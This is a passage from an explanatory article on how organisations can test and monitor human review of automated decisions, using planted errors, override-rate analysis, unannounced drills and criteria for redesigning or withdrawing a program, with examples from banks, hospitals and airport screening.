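Comparing individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a first indication, and it took about 100 planted images per screener while the average score was below 90 per cent. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. That took 214 images on average over the four years, and 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose over time because most screeners came to find nearly all the planted images, which left little difference between their scores.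 The researchers advise replacing the easy images when this happens.

### What a low override rate means

Many organisations look at how often reviewers override the machine because they already have the figure, but it doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose they override five decisions in 1,000. The program may have made five errors, all of which they caught, or 50, of which they missed 45. It's also possible that all five overrides were mistakes. A high approval rate for a coding agent's permission prompts is just as ambiguous.

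To tell these possibilities apart, an organisation needs to record the reviewer's first judgement, the machine's advice, the final decision and the outcome, which shows whether each was right.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the reviewer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the reviewer |
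| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither noticed the problem |

The override rate never includes the cases in the last row, although they may be the worst ones. If these cases are common, the reviewer and the machine may be relying on the same faulty information, and the organisation needs a check that uses different information.

Recording a first judgement takes time, so the bank could do it for one case in ten. These judgements also give a rough estimate of how well people work unaided, which the second standard requires. The estimate may be too low, because people who know that advice is coming may not try as hard. Outcomes are harder to get, because a bank rarely learns all the facts about an account it closed. It should therefore thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases, including some in which the reviewer and the program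 agreed.

### Changes that no single reviewer can see

Suppose a software update raises the error rate of the bank's program from 2 to 20 per cent on one type of account, which makes up one case in 50. Each of the bank's ten reviewers sees about six of these accounts a week. If they catch half of the errors, each reviewer will override the program on such an account about once every two weeks, which will not seem unusual. But the bank as a whole will record about six of these overrides a week, up from fewer than one.

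The bank should watch for that change by tracking the program's decisions, the first judgements that disagree with them, overrides and review times, broken down by type of case and software version. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to notice such shifts, because they can use monitoring tools across many patients.

Gaube and colleagues divide this work into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers watch for gradual changes across many reports and retrain the program. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A problem noticed in one layer must reach someone who can act on it. In one of their examples, a hospital's clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and informs the supplier.

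Monitoring can fail too. If reviewers stop objecting, the override rate may stay low while the program gets worse, so the bank still needs planted errors and full investigations. An attacker could also target the monitoring, so nobody who can alter the program should have access to the logs or the list of planted cases.

### Exercises without warning

A drill that staff expect shows only whether they can do the work by hand. To find out whether they would notice that they need to, an organisation has to switch off the automation without telling the people on duty.

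Airports' covert tests are a useful model. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping them alongside planted images, partly because screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it didn't plant an image. Covert tests also cover more of the work, such as searching bags by hand. After a test, staff at the airport the researchers studied discussed the result with the screeners and reassessed how difficult the test had been.

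There is little published evidence on unannounced exercises with the automation off, so an organisation should start cautiously. A hospital could tell its nurses to expect an exercise within the next three months. On the day, a senior nurse would disconnect the dosing program on one ward while a colleague checked every dose, as in an announced drill. Either of them could end the exercise at once. They would record when somebody noticed the disconnection and whom that person told, then compare the times with the handover budget.

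The hospital should also test whether nurses notice when the program appears to work but gives wrong doses, since this is much harder to spot than a blank screen. It should run this test in a simulator, because it involves showing nurses dangerous doses.

### Find out why the review failed

A detection rate of 40 per cent shows that a review process is weak but not what to fix. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

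- Causal power: they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders fails this condition.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

The first two conditions match the authority and information that any decision-maker needs. The organisation is also partly responsible for the last two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the work more stimulating and giving people more autonomy, which may help them stay attentive and motivated.

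Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions by argument and do not measure how much attention or knowledge is enough. In their account, a person knows enough if they can achieve the relevant goals, so an organisation still has to test whether its reviewers can.

Gaube and colleagues break the problem into smaller questions. Suppose a reviewer closes a planted account even though the customer's reply explained the payments. The organisation can check whether the reply was available to her, whether she noticed it, and whether she understood that it explained the payments. It can also check whether she had the authority and the time to keep the account open. She needs a different screen if the reply wasn't available, but may need fewer cases if she didn't have enough time.

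Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for recording who monitors what, how often, and what each person can do about a problem. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for planning a test, but nobody has shown that organisations using it suffer less harm. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is difficult.

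### Redesign, automate further or withdraw

An organisation should decide before a test which results would make it change the system, because managers may be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

Redesigning the review process makes sense when reviewers could contribute more than it lets them. This is the case if their first judgements are often right but the system's advice then misleads them, if they miss errors because the evidence is hard to find, or if they catch far fewer errors late in a shift. The organisation can change the screen, the order of steps or the workload, then repeat the test with new planted errors.

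If redesigning the review doesn't help enough, more automation may be better. Suppose that in 10,000 cases reviewers correct 60 of the program's errors but wrongly override 140 correct decisions. After a redesign, they correct 90 and wrongly override 110. If both kinds of mistake do about the same harm, review still adds 20 mistakes overall, and it takes up the reviewers' time. The organisation should then stop routine approval, as long as somebody can correct the program's mistakes afterwards.

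An organisation should withdraw a program if people do better without it, even after a redesign. It should also withdraw a program if reviewers miss too many errors that could cause severe, irreversible harm and no other safeguard stops them. Withdrawal can be partial. If a diagnostic program fails only on children, a hospital can keep using it for adults. But an organisation can withdraw a program only if it has people who can do the work. If too few nurses can still work out doses by hand, the hospital may have to keep using a program it knows is unsafe, with extra checks, while it trains more nurses to do so.
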